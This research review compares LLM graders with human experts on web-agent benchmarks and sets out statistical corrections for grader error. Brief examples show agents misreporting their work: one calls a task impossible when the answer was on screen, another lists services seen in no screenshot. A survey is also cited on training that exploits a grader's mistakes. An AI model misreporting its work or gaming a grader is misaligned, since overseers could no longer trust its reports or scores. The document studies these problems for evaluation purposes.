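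Six experts who research web agents labelled the runs. They saw the screenshots, the actions and the agent's stated reasoning, and could open the task's website if those weren't enough. For each run they recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had done anything unnecessary that could have side effects, and whether it had repeated the same actions in a loop. A second expert also labelled the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs, and the two experts agreed on success 89.3% of the time. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gives a kappa of 0.78 for 84 runs with two labels.

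Lù and colleagues tested 12 graders on 1,106 of the runs. Three follow earlier designs. Two of these are versions of AER, which reads the agent's thoughts and actions along with either the last screenshot or a written description of it. The third, NNetNav, reads summaries of how the page changed at each step. The other nine graders use a simpler design, in which one model reads the agent's actions and reasoning and the last page, as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree, then answers the experts' questions in a single call.

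None of the 12 graders had a precision above 70%, so the experts judged at least 30% of the runs that each grader passed to be failures. The published rates imply 295 successes among the 1,106 runs, which is enough to calculate the other columns here for five of the graders and for the benchmarks' own scripts.

| Grader | Precision | FPR | FNR | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 69.8% | 13% | 17% | 0.66 |
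| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 12% | 24% | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, accessibility tree | 64.3% | 18% | 10% | 0.64 |
| AER, described screenshot | 67.7% | 12% | 28% | 0.58 |
| NNetNav | 52.5% | 27% | 18% | 0.47 |
| Benchmarks' own scripts | 83.8% | 4% | 44% | 0.58 |

The 70% ceiling on precision makes the best graders look worse than they were. The GPT-4o grader wrongly passed 106 of 811 failed runs, and its precision was low partly because the agents succeeded in only 27% of runs. At the same error rates, its precision would have been about 80% on the runs that Xue and colleagues labelled, where agents succeeded 39% of the time. Its actual kappa of 0.66 is close to the 0.69 that WebJudge achieved on those runs.

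The GPT-4o grader was less reliable than a second expert. It agreed with the experts on 252 of 310 WebArena runs (81%), with a kappa of 0.62.

Results also varied a lot between benchmarks. On WorkArena's basic office tasks, one version of AER made no wrong passes, while on VisualWebArena no grader's precision reached 65%. The graders were good at detecting when an agent was repeating itself but very poor at judging side effects. The experts found side effects in 72 runs, while the GPT-4o grader reported them in roughly 860.

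The grader wrongly passed some runs because it missed a detail of the instruction. One user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the grader described it as purchased. In another run, the agent found the driving time between two places in Pittsburgh but reported that the task was impossible. The grader noted that the time was on the screen and passed the run, although the user never got an answer.

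### Showing the grader text, a picture or neither

Lù and colleagues also varied what the grader could see of the last page, but only with GPT-4o mini, one of the weaker models. All four versions could read the agent's actions and reasoning.

| View of the last page | Wrong passes | Wrong failures | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 159 | 41 | 200 |
| Screenshot | 127 | 64 | 191 |
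| Both | 147 | 54 | 201 |
| Neither | 141 | 77 | 218 |

The grader given both made slightly more errors than the one given only the screenshot, and Lù and colleagues conclude that the extra information was a distraction. The difference is ten runs in 1,106, so it may be chance. More surprisingly, the grader given neither made only about 10% more errors than the others, so GPT-4o mini must have based most of its verdicts on the agent's own record of what it did and why.

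Lù and colleagues tested four models with both accessibility trees and screenshots. All four recognised more successes with the tree. Three had slightly higher precision with the screenshot, while GPT-4o had higher precision with the tree.

### Scripts and language models make opposite mistakes

The benchmarks' own scripts agreed with the experts on 944 of the 1,106 runs, close to the GPT-4o grader's 950. But they wrongly passed only 32 runs and wrongly failed 130. For example, one WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The script accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it fails an agent that gives the same answer in a full sentence.

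These errors change the agents' scores and, in one case, their order:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o grader | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

The experts scored GPT-4o nine points above Qwen2.5-VL, but the scripts scored it three points below. A developer choosing between the two models would have done better with the GPT-4o grader than with the scripts, even though the grader overestimated both models.

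The scripts' 44% false negative rate may not hold for the benchmarks as a whole. For WebArena, Lù and colleagues drew up to eight tasks from each combination of website and checking method, so rare kinds of check make up a larger share of their sample than of the benchmark. A later audit found that the experts passed some runs they should probably have failed. When a script failed one of those runs, its verdict was counted as a false negative, though it was probably correct.

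### Newer graders on the same runs

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested much newer models on 292 AgentRewardBench runs in the autumn of 2026. The study is mainly about decision models, which answer a fixed question with a probability and write no text, so they are cheap to run. It compares them with ordinary language models. The published rates fit 92 successes and 200 failures, which gives these results:

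| Grader | Precision | FPR | FNR | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 89.3% | 3% | 46% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 81.1% | 7% | 35% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 77.3% | 9% | 37% | 0.57 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 2% | 65% | 0.39 |
| Kev-4B, a small decision model | 65.3% | 22% | 12% | 0.61 |

Precision is no longer capped at 70%. Opus 5.5 wrongly passed only six runs, but it failed 42 of the 92 runs that the experts had passed. None of these kappas is higher than the 0.66 of the GPT-4o grader from 2025. The two samples differ, so small differences in kappa mean little, but the newer models seem stricter without agreeing more with the experts.

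This strictness comes partly from Subramanian's threshold, which passed a run only if the grader gave it at least a 0.5 probability of success. If you pick one successful and one failed run at random, Opus 5.5 gives the successful one the higher probability about 93% of the time, the best result among the models listed here. A lower threshold would therefore probably recover many of the missed successes but also pass a few more failed runs. Mistakes in the experts' labels may explain some of the other misses.

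*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) extends this kind of comparison to phone agents, with four published grading methods and a simple baseline. Its annotators also record whether each task was achievable, which helps separate an agent's mistakes from faults in the task.

### CUAVerifierBench

Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench to test graders on process as well as outcome. All its runs come from one agent, Microsoft's small model Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled 140 runs on tasks from the WebTailBench benchmark. Annotators hired through Browserbase labelled another 106 on tasks from Online-Mind2Web, with at least two people judging each run.

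The table compares the graders' verdicts with the human outcome labels. WebVoyager's grader and WebJudge each appear twice, once with an older model and once with GPT-5.2, which the Universal Verifier also uses.

| Grader and model | In-house: kappa | FPR | FNR | Outside: kappa | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
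| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa and the lowest false positive rate on both sets. The in-house result is biased in its favour, because Rosset tuned the verifier on those same 140 labels. On the outside set, which is the fairer test, its kappa was 0.58 and it failed 31% of the runs that people passed. The 31% is very uncertain, because the published rates are consistent with only 17 successes among the 106 runs. It represents about five missed successes (95% confidence interval roughly 13% to 53%).

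WebJudge does far worse here than in its designers' own check. Xue and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.69 and a false positive rate of 9% on Online-Mind2Web, while Rosset and colleagues measured 0.26 and 40% on tasks from the same benchmark. Fara-7B succeeded in only 17 of 106 runs, but this low success rate explains little of the difference, since WebJudge's original error rates would still have given a kappa of about 0.63 on those runs.

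A more likely reason is that the two groups of annotators defined success differently. Xue and colleagues' annotators didn't see the agent's final answer, and neither does WebJudge. Rosset and colleagues' annotators had to fail a run if the agent found the right page but gave the user a wrong answer. A grader's kappa therefore depends both on whether it applies the same rules as the annotators and on how accurately it applies them.

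### Giving the older graders a newer model

To test whether the Universal Verifier did better than WebVoyager's grader and WebJudge only because it ran on a better model, Rosset and colleagues ran both of those graders on GPT-5.2 without changing their prompts or how they choose screenshots.

WebVoyager and WebJudge both became stricter. On the in-house set, WebVoyager's false positive rate fell from 45% to 10%, but its false negative rate rose from 24% to 44%. WebJudge's false positive rate fell from 22% to 7%, but its false negative rate rose from 33% to 57%, and its kappa fell. On the outside set, both graders' kappas rose but stayed well below the Universal Verifier's.

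Rosset and colleagues' conclusion that the verifier's advantage comes from its design and not from the model is only partly right. On the outside set, switching to GPT-5.2 raised WebVoyager's kappa from 0.13 to 0.36, closing about half the gap to the Universal Verifier's 0.58. The older graders' prompts may also have suited their original models better, and nobody adjusted them for GPT-5.2.

The opposite swap gives better evidence for the design. Rosset and colleagues ran the Universal Verifier on GPT-4o and found a kappa of 0.53 on the in-house set, higher than WebVoyager's grader achieved with either model. With o4-mini, the verifier's kappa was 0.59, compared with 0.44 for WebJudge on the same model. But the verifier's false positive rate with GPT-4o was 36%. The design seems to account for much of the agreement with people, but the near-zero false positive rate also requires a strict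 model.

### Annotators changed their labels after seeing the verdict

The outside annotators judged each run twice. The first time, they saw the task, the run and the verifier's list of criteria without any scores. Then they saw the verifier's verdict, scores and reasoning, and said whether they agreed.

They changed 34 outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure. Two more changes also brought the annotator into line with the verifier, and only one went against it. The published rates are detailed enough to reconstruct the majority labels for all 106 runs, of which the verifier passed 15:

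| | Before seeing the verdict | After |
|---|---|---|
| People and verifier both passed | 11 | 11 |
| Only the verifier passed | 4 | 4 |
| Only people passed | 18 | 6 |
| Both failed | 73 | 85 |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |

The kappa of 0.58 in the comparison of graders was calculated against the later labels. It differs from the 0.63 here because it averages three repeats of the verifier. Against the labels that people gave independently, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, and the verifier failed 62% of the runs that those people had passed.

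Annotators may have deferred to the verifier's detailed explanations, but one annotator's comments point to real misses that anyone can check against the trace. In one run, an agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the filters correctly, and the annotator passed the run, but a cheaper car was visible in the results. In another run, the agent listed services at a UPS pickup point that appeared in none of the screenshots. The annotator accepted them because they sounded like normal UPS services.

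The pattern of changes also suggests that people weren't simply deferring to the verifier. They came to accept most of its fail verdicts, but they still failed four runs that it passed. If they had been deferring, they would probably have accepted those passes too, though four is a small number.

On the other hand, the two annotators of each run disagreed on 21 of 103 runs before seeing the verifier's verdict and on 18 afterwards. Correcting plain mistakes should have brought them closer together than that. Some of the verifier's objections evidently convinced one annotator but not the other.

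Most of the changes were probably corrections, but the study can't show how many were. Rosset and colleagues could have asked new annotators to judge the changed runs without seeing any verdict. They could also have shown some annotators a wrong verdict with an equally detailed explanation, to measure how easily it persuaded them.

The uncertainty also affects the ranking of the graders, because Rosset and colleagues compared the older graders only with the later labels. With GPT-5.2, WebVoyager's grader marked 39 runs as successes, including 14 of the 17 successes in the later labels. Suppose it also passed six of the 12 runs that people relabelled from success to failure, and that they relabelled none from failure to success. Its kappa against the original labels would then be 0.40, close to the Universal Verifier's 0.39. The verifier may well be better, but we can't establish this from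 the outside set until someone scores every grader against the original labels.

### How well people agree with each other

Disagreement between people limits how closely any grader can match them. On the outside set, annotators agreed more about outcome than about process:

| What people judged | Kappa before seeing the verdict | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Process, yes or no | 0.45 | 0.40 |
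| Process, score of at least 0.8 | 0.36 | – |

The kappa for outcome fell even though the annotators agreed slightly more often afterwards, on 82.5% of runs, up from 79.6%. They were passing fewer runs by then, so they would have agreed more often by chance, which kappa corrects for.

Process is harder to judge because annotators have to decide whether each step was reasonable given what the agent knew. Two annotators' process scores differed by 0.21 on average. The 0.8 threshold adds to the disagreement because scores as close as 0.75 and 0.85 count as a failure and a success.

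Rosset and colleagues say that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. For process, this holds even with the original labels, where the verifier's kappa of 0.43 lies between the two figures for agreement between people. For outcome, it holds only with the later labels. In the original labels, made before anyone had seen a verdict, two people agreed with a kappa of 0.57, while the verifier agreed with the majority at 0.39.

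The AgentRewardBench experts agreed with each other much more (kappa 0.78). They knew the tasks well, could inspect the websites, and were judging runs on WebArena, where many questions have a single correct answer. Neither figure should be taken as typical of human agreement on web tasks.

### Do graders believe the agent's own account?

Lù and colleagues found that graders often accept an agent's description of its work even when the description is wrong. It is less clear how much of graders' leniency comes from these descriptions.

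CUAVerifierBench gives indirect evidence of how reading the agent's final answer affects grading, because WebVoyager's grader reads it and WebJudge doesn't. With their older models, WebVoyager's grader wrongly passed many more runs than WebJudge. When both used GPT-5.2, their false positive rates were close, at 10% for WebVoyager's grader and 7% for WebJudge on the in-house set, and 28% and 26% on the outside set. This suggests that reading the answer leads to fewer wrong passes with a newer model, although the two graders differ in other ways too. The Universal Verifier also reads the answer, and it had the lowest false positive rate of all the graders.

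In a controlled experiment, Li had three language models grade 2,100 patches (proposed software fixes) that 21 coding agents had written for 100 reported problems. Each model judged every patch without any message, with the agent's closing message about it, and with a message the same agent had written about a different problem. Automated tests had already determined which patches worked.

Showing graders the agent's own message made no clear difference to their false positive rate, which changed by −1.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. The confidence intervals allow for an average increase of at most about 3.5 points. The graders were very lenient even without the message. In Li's main experiment, where they saw only the patches, they wrongly passed between 40% and 66% of a typical agent's failed patches.

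The result may not carry over to web tasks. A grader can check a claim against the whole patch, but screenshots of a website don't always show enough for such a check. Li also tested only closing messages, while AgentRewardBench's graders read the agent's reasoning at every step.

The agent's ability seems to matter more. In a new analysis of AgentRewardBench, Li compared how often graders passed different agents' failed runs on the same tasks. All 15 graders in the released data, including the scripts, passed failed runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the four agents, more often than the other agents' (by 5.0 points on average), and those by Llama 3.3, the weakest, less often (by 6.7 points). Four agents are too few to establish a trend, but Li found the same pattern among 35 coding agents, where the graders' false positive rates on the same problems were 21 to 26 points higher for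 the stronger half.

A strong agent's failed run probably looks more like a success than a weaker agent's does, with most steps done correctly and one detail wrong. If so, a grader that worked well on the agents of 2025 may wrongly pass more of a newer agent's failures. Its designers would then need to check it again on runs by that agent.

Li made 14 comparisons of how graders treat failed runs by their own model and by other agents, and concludes that any preference for a grader's own model is modest or absent. The Claude 3.7 grader passed Claude's failed runs 5.7 points more often than other agents' failed runs, which can look like favouritism, but graders built on other models were lenient with Claude too. The Llama grader passed Llama's failed runs 7.9 points less often than those of other agents.

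## How grader errors distort a reported success rate

A benchmark reports the share of runs that its grader passed. That share leaves out the successes the grader missed and includes the failures it wrongly passed. If p is the agent's true success rate, then

reported rate = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this relation to work out the direction of the error. A grader tends to overstate weak agents, because most of their runs are failures that it might pass. It tends to understate strong agents, because most of their runs are successes that it might miss. The two kinds of mistake cancel exactly when

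p = FPR / (FPR + FNR)

### Two graders and one weak agent

Microsoft's Fara-7B truly succeeded in about 16% of the outside-labelled runs in CUAVerifierBench, a figure recovered from the published accuracies. The error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured on those runs give the following results for WebJudge (with o4-mini) and the Universal Verifier:

| | WebJudge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
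| FPR | 40% | 8% |
| FNR | 12% | 31% |
| Real successes passed, as a share of all runs | 14.1% | 11.0% |
| Failures passed, as a share of all runs | 33.6% | 6.7% |
| Reported success rate | 48% | 18% |
| Precision | 30% | 62% |
| True rate at which the errors cancel | 77% | 21% |

WebJudge would triple the agent's reported success rate. The Universal Verifier would come within two percentage points of the true rate, but partly because its errors cancel out. It missed about five of the 17 successes and wrongly passed about seven of the 89 failures, so its roughly 12 mistakes raised the number of reported successes by only about two.

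This would not happen with a much stronger agent. If the error rates stayed the same and an agent truly succeeded on 90% of tasks, the Universal Verifier would report 63% and WebJudge 83%. WebJudge's score would then be more accurate, even though WebJudge is far worse on Fara-7B.

### Working back to the true rate

Solving the first equation for p gives

p = (reported rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

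Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For WebJudge, it gives (0.477 − 0.40) / 0.48 = 0.16, and for the Universal Verifier (0.178 − 0.08) / 0.61 = 0.16. Both results must match the true rate because the error rates come from the same runs. The formula is useful for runs that nobody has labelled.

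Correcting a model's score with error rates measured on another model's runs can give an impossible result. When Zhang and colleagues had people check ClawBench's grader on Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, its false positive rate was 4% and its false negative rate was 11%. Correcting for those rates changes Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score from 3.3% to −0.9%. With a 4% false positive rate, the grader would pass about six runs even if all 153 had failed, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had only five passes. If the error rates apply to this model, its score is no evidence that it completed any task.

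### Shrinking gaps and reversed rankings

When a grader has the same error rates for two agents, subtracting one reported rate from the other gives

reported gap = true gap × (1 − FNR − FPR)

A true lead of ten points would appear as 4.8 points with WebJudge's error rates and 6.1 with the Universal Verifier's. The order of the agents stays the same, apart from chance. The factor in brackets is Youden's J, a standard measure of a test's quality. It equals 1 when the grader makes no mistakes and falls to 0 when the grader passes successes and failures at the same rate, which makes its verdicts uninformative.

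The order can change if the error rates differ by agent, as they seem to on ClawBench. Suppose a grader misses 20% of both agents' successes but passes 10% of agent A's failures and 30% of agent B's:

| | True rate | FPR | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20% | 10% | 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 24% |
| Agent B | 15% | 30% | 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 37.5% |

Agent B is worse but appears to lead by 13.5 points. Testing more tasks would only make this wrong result look more certain.

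*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in real data where grading reversed the ranking of two models. Two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from a benchmark with known answers, and a larger model, Mistral Large, graded them. Gemma actually did 4.8 points better than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

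Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates made the mistake worse. Gemma appeared 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 to 49 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Dividing by a J close to zero magnifies small errors in the estimates.

### How wide the margins are

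Even a perfect grader leaves some uncertainty, because a benchmark contains a limited number of tasks. Sonnet 4.6's score of 33.3% on ClawBench comes from 51 passes in 153 runs. If the tasks are like a random sample of everyday web tasks, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.333 × 0.667 / 153) = 0.075

or ±7.5 points, roughly 26% to 41%. The score of Qwen 3.5, in second place, falls just inside that range. The margin on the difference between two agents is usually narrower when both attempt the same tasks, because they tend to find the same ones hard. Researchers should therefore compare them task by task instead of checking whether their separate intervals overlap.

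Correcting for grader errors widens the margin, because the error rates are also estimates. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the formula that Lee and colleagues use is

margin = 1.96 × √[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁] / (1 − FNR − FPR)

Here r is the reported rate, n is the number of graded runs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of failures and successes that people labelled to measure the error rates. If a new model also scored 33.3% on ClawBench, and the grader had the same error rates for it as for Sonnet 4.6, its corrected score would be 34.6%, with a margin of about ±10 points instead of ±7.5.

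The margins are even wider for a weaker grader such as the Universal Verifier. With its error rates, estimated from those 17 successes and 89 failures, a corrected score of 16% would have a margin of about ±10 points even if the verifier graded an unlimited number of runs.

The 106 human labels alone give 16% ± 7 points for Fara-7B, so using them to correct the grader would be a poor use of them if the aim were only to score that agent. Lee and colleagues found the same with seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With the same number of human labels, the human verdicts alone would have been more precise than any judge's corrected verdicts. Their formulas imply that if the FPR and FNR are equal, both must be below about 15% before the correction can do better than human labels alone.

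### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels more efficiently. People label a random sample of one agent's runs, and the grader judges all of them. The difference between the grader's and people's pass rates on the sample shows how far the grader is off, and researchers subtract it from the grader's pass rate on the remaining runs:

estimate = grader's rate on unlabelled runs − (grader's rate − people's rate on labelled runs)

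Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and people label 100 of them. People pass 16 of the 100 and the grader passes 48, so the grader's pass rate is 32 percentage points too high. If the grader passes 47% of the other 900, the estimated success rate is 47 − 32 = 15%.

With a poor grader, this can be less precise than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the grader's verdicts a weight, λ:

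estimate = people's rate + λ(grader's rate on unlabelled runs − grader's rate on labelled runs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. Researchers estimate the λ that gives the narrowest margin of error. In the example, with WebJudge's error rates, λ would be about 0.23, and the estimated success rate would be 16 + 0.23 × (47 − 48) = 15.8%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Their formulas give these approximate margins for an agent with a true rate of 16%, with 100 labelled runs and 900 others:

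| Method | WebJudge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| People's labels alone | ±7.2 points | ±7.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±20.3 | ±10.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±10.4 | ±7.1 |
| PPI++ | ±6.8 | ±6.0 |

The gain over people alone is modest with either grader. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses it as an effective number of human labels:

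effective labels = labels / [1 − ρ²(1 − labels / all runs)]

where ρ² is the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's. For WebJudge, ρ² is about 0.12, so 900 extra verdicts are worth only 13 more human labels. For the Universal Verifier it is 0.34, and they are worth about 45. ClawBench's grader did much better on Sonnet 4.6's runs, with a ρ² of 0.73. At that level, 100 human labels would do the work of about 290.

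Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a grader whose ρ² is below 0.2. By that standard, WebJudge isn't worth using on Fara-7B's runs, and the Universal Verifier falls slightly short of 0.4.

PPI++ also gave the best results in Fiedler's biology comparison. It correctly put Gemma ahead but still overestimated the lead at 14.9 points. The true lead was 4.8 points, which fell outside the method's interval of 5.9 to 23.7.

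### When a new agent fails in new ways

Prediction-powered inference needs new human labels for each agent. For example, if WebJudge had the same error rates as on Fara-7B when grading an agent with a true success rate of 60%, it would report 69%. Subtracting the 32 points by which it overstated Fara-7B's success rate would give 37%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator would give the correct 60%, because it accounts for the different mix of successes and failures. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

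Correcting a reported success rate for grader errors works only if the grader's error rates carry over to the new agent, and they may not. Suppose a grader passes 2% of runs in which the agent gave up early and 40% of runs in which it finished with one wrong detail. For an old agent that gives up early in 90% of its failures and gets one detail wrong in the rest, the false positive rate (FPR) is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. For a new agent that gives up early in only 30% of its failures, the same grader's FPR is 28.6%. If the new agent's true success rate is 50% and the grader's false negative rate is 20%, the reported rate is 54%. Correcting this with the old FPR gives 65%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected score.

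Correcting a success rate with published error rates can produce an even larger mistake. WebJudge's designers measured a false positive rate of 9% and a false negative rate of 23%. Using those rates to correct WebJudge's 48% success rate for Fara-7B gives 57%, but human annotators put the true rate at 16%. The two groups of annotators defined success differently, and an error rate applies only to the definition used to measure it.

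None of these methods corrects mistakes in the human labels. Rosset and colleagues' annotators changed some of their initial labels, which lowered Fara-7B's human-labeled success rate from 27% to 16%. A correction based on the initial labels would move the estimate toward 27%.

Training an agent on a grader's verdicts can also make earlier measurements of the grader's error rate invalid. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of graders for robots, explains that training pushes the robot's control program towards behaviour that the grader scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. The survey recommends measuring the grader's errors on runs from both the start and the end of training. The same reasoning applies to web agents trained this way.

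### What to label and report

A grader's scores can need correction even when the grader agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a biased grader agreed with people at a kappa of 0.81, but statistical tests on its raw scores found a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Arawjo advises researchers to randomly choose which runs to label, and to keep them separate from those used to adjust the grader's prompt. Picking runs because they look doubtful would make the sample non-random. To compare agents on the same tasks, people should label every agent's run on each sampled task. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume that sampling does not depend on earlier results, although newer versions relax this.

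The recommended minimum is 30 human labels per agent, with a floor of 15. Thirty is few for a weak agent, since a random sample of 30 Fara-7B runs would contain about five successes, and the human labels alone would give a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points. A small sample can also mislead if the grader agrees with every human label in it, because the correction then treats the grader as flawless. Arawjo suggests adding one invented false positive and one invented false negative to the sample, and disclosing them.

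A published score should come with the grader's exact model and prompt, the number of human labels and how researchers chose them, and both error rates with confidence intervals. Fiedler adds that papers comparing models should say whether they used shared or separate error rates, and report the difference in J. A small difference in J is not enough to justify sharing error rates. On mathematics questions, the interval for that difference included zero, but the shared correction with Mistral Large put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was truly 0.3 points ahead. The interval for the corrected gap excluded a tie.

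## Audits of verdicts that benchmarks have already issued

Correcting a score statistically requires new human labels, but many published scores come with traces that anyone can still read. Auditors use these traces to check whether the original verdicts were right. The result depends on which runs they review. If they review only recorded failures, they can find successes that the grader missed but not failures that it wrongly passed, so the corrected score can only rise, whereas reviewing only recorded passes can only lower it.

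### Checking 150 recorded failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Of these, 93 came from AgentRewardBench and 57 from OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the desktop benchmark OSWorld.

The auditors sorted the runs into four groups. In genuine failures, the agent did not do the task. In rejected successes, the agent did the task but the benchmark's check marked it as a failure. In runs on broken tasks, the agent could not have completed the task, for example because a website blocked it or the reference answer was out of date. The remaining runs left too little evidence to decide.

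| Benchmark | Wrong verdicts | Rejected successes | Broken tasks | Genuine failures | Unclear | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 5 (21.7%) | 5 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 23 |
| AssistantBench | 5 (21.7%) | 0 | 5 | 16 | 2 | 23 |
| OSWorld | 10 (17.5%) | 8 | 2 | 47 | 0 | 57 |
| VisualWebArena | 3 (13.0%) | 3 | 0 | 18 | 2 | 23 |
| WorkArena | 0 (0.0%) | 0 | 0 | 23 | 1 | 24 |
| All | 23 (15.3%) | 16 | 7 | 122 | 5 | 150 |

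Overall, 23 of the 150 verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The samples from single benchmarks are too small to rank the benchmarks by error rate. Five wrong verdicts in 23 WebArena runs are consistent with a true error rate of about 10% to 42%. None of the sampled WorkArena verdicts was wrong, but its true error rate could still be up to 14%.

One WebArena task concerned which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. The agent correctly listed all five, but the check marked it as failed. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. An OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

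A corrected score should count rejected successes as successes and exclude broken tasks from the total. Suppose a benchmark passes an agent on 40 of 100 tasks, and the audit's overall rates apply to the 60 failures. About 6.4 of those failures would be rejected successes and 2.8 would be broken tasks, so the corrected success rate would be 46.4 / 97.2, or 48%.

The verdict on the CAPTCHA run may have been right. The user didn't get a restaurant, so the run would fail on Rosset and colleagues' outcome score, which measures whether the user got what they asked for. All five of AssistantBench's wrong verdicts were on broken tasks. If the website blocked the agent in each of them, AssistantBench's rate of wrong verdicts would be zero under the outcome score instead of 21.7%.

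### How far the auditors agreed

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, first labelled all 150 runs separately. They agreed on the verdict for 139 of them (kappa 0.71), but often disagreed about why an agent had failed. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels. These were the 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus a random 30 on which they had agreed. The human labels decided these runs, with a majority vote when the two groups disagreed. The other 46 runs kept the models' shared label without human review.

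On the 104 runs that Claude, GPT-5.5 and both human groups all labelled, Claude judged 7.7% of the benchmarks' verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each judged 13.5% wrong, and the other human group judged 20.2% wrong. This spread is about as wide as the published confidence interval, which reflects only sampling error.

The two human groups agreed with each other moderately well (kappa 0.59), but each agreed much less with the models (0.19 to 0.32). These runs were harder than average because they included every run the models had disputed. The low agreement with people still gives some reason to doubt the 46 labels that came from models alone.

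Auditors also need the screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed them, GPT-5.5 found 8 rejected successes instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

AgentRewardBench's experts judged that 130 of the 909 runs the scripts had failed were successes (14%), compared with eight of 93 (9%) in this audit. The difference could be due to chance, and Dong and colleagues also used a different mix of benchmarks.

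### Every failure by one model on WebArena-Lite

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed every failed run by GPT-5.5 on 165 of WebArena's tasks. They tested four versions of the agent, all of which kept notes on their progress. Two also received written guidance on how to do similar tasks.

| Version of the agent | Passes by script | Successes after review |
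|---|---|---|
| Notes, up to 15 actions | 49 | 58 |
| Notes and guidance, up to 15 actions | 49 | 61 |
| Notes, up to 25 actions | 43 | 57 |
| Notes and guidance, up to 25 actions | 51 | 63 |

Reviewers overturned a failure only if the trace showed that the agent had done the task. They accepted an equivalent answer in another format, harmless extra words, or a change to the site that the script had missed. They did not accept the agent's own notes as proof. In one run, the agent entered the right dates for a sales report but never ran the report, so the failure stood.

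In total, the reviewers found that 47 of the 468 attempts the scripts had marked as failures, or 10%, were successes. Correcting these raised the four scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points and changed some comparisons. Under the scripts' grading, the guidance made no difference when the agent was allowed 15 actions, but after the review the guided agent was three tasks ahead. With notes alone, the scripts had the agent completing six fewer tasks when it was allowed more actions, but after the review the difference was one task. Each version attempted every task only once, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

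Gan and colleagues did not review the passes, which may also contain errors. When Lù and colleagues' experts labelled WebArena runs for AgentRewardBench, they rejected 21% of those that the scripts had passed. If the same share of the best version's 51 passes were wrong, subtracting about 11 and keeping the 12 successes that the reviewers added would give a score of about 52, close to the original 51. The 21% comes from older agents, so it may not apply to GPT-5.5.

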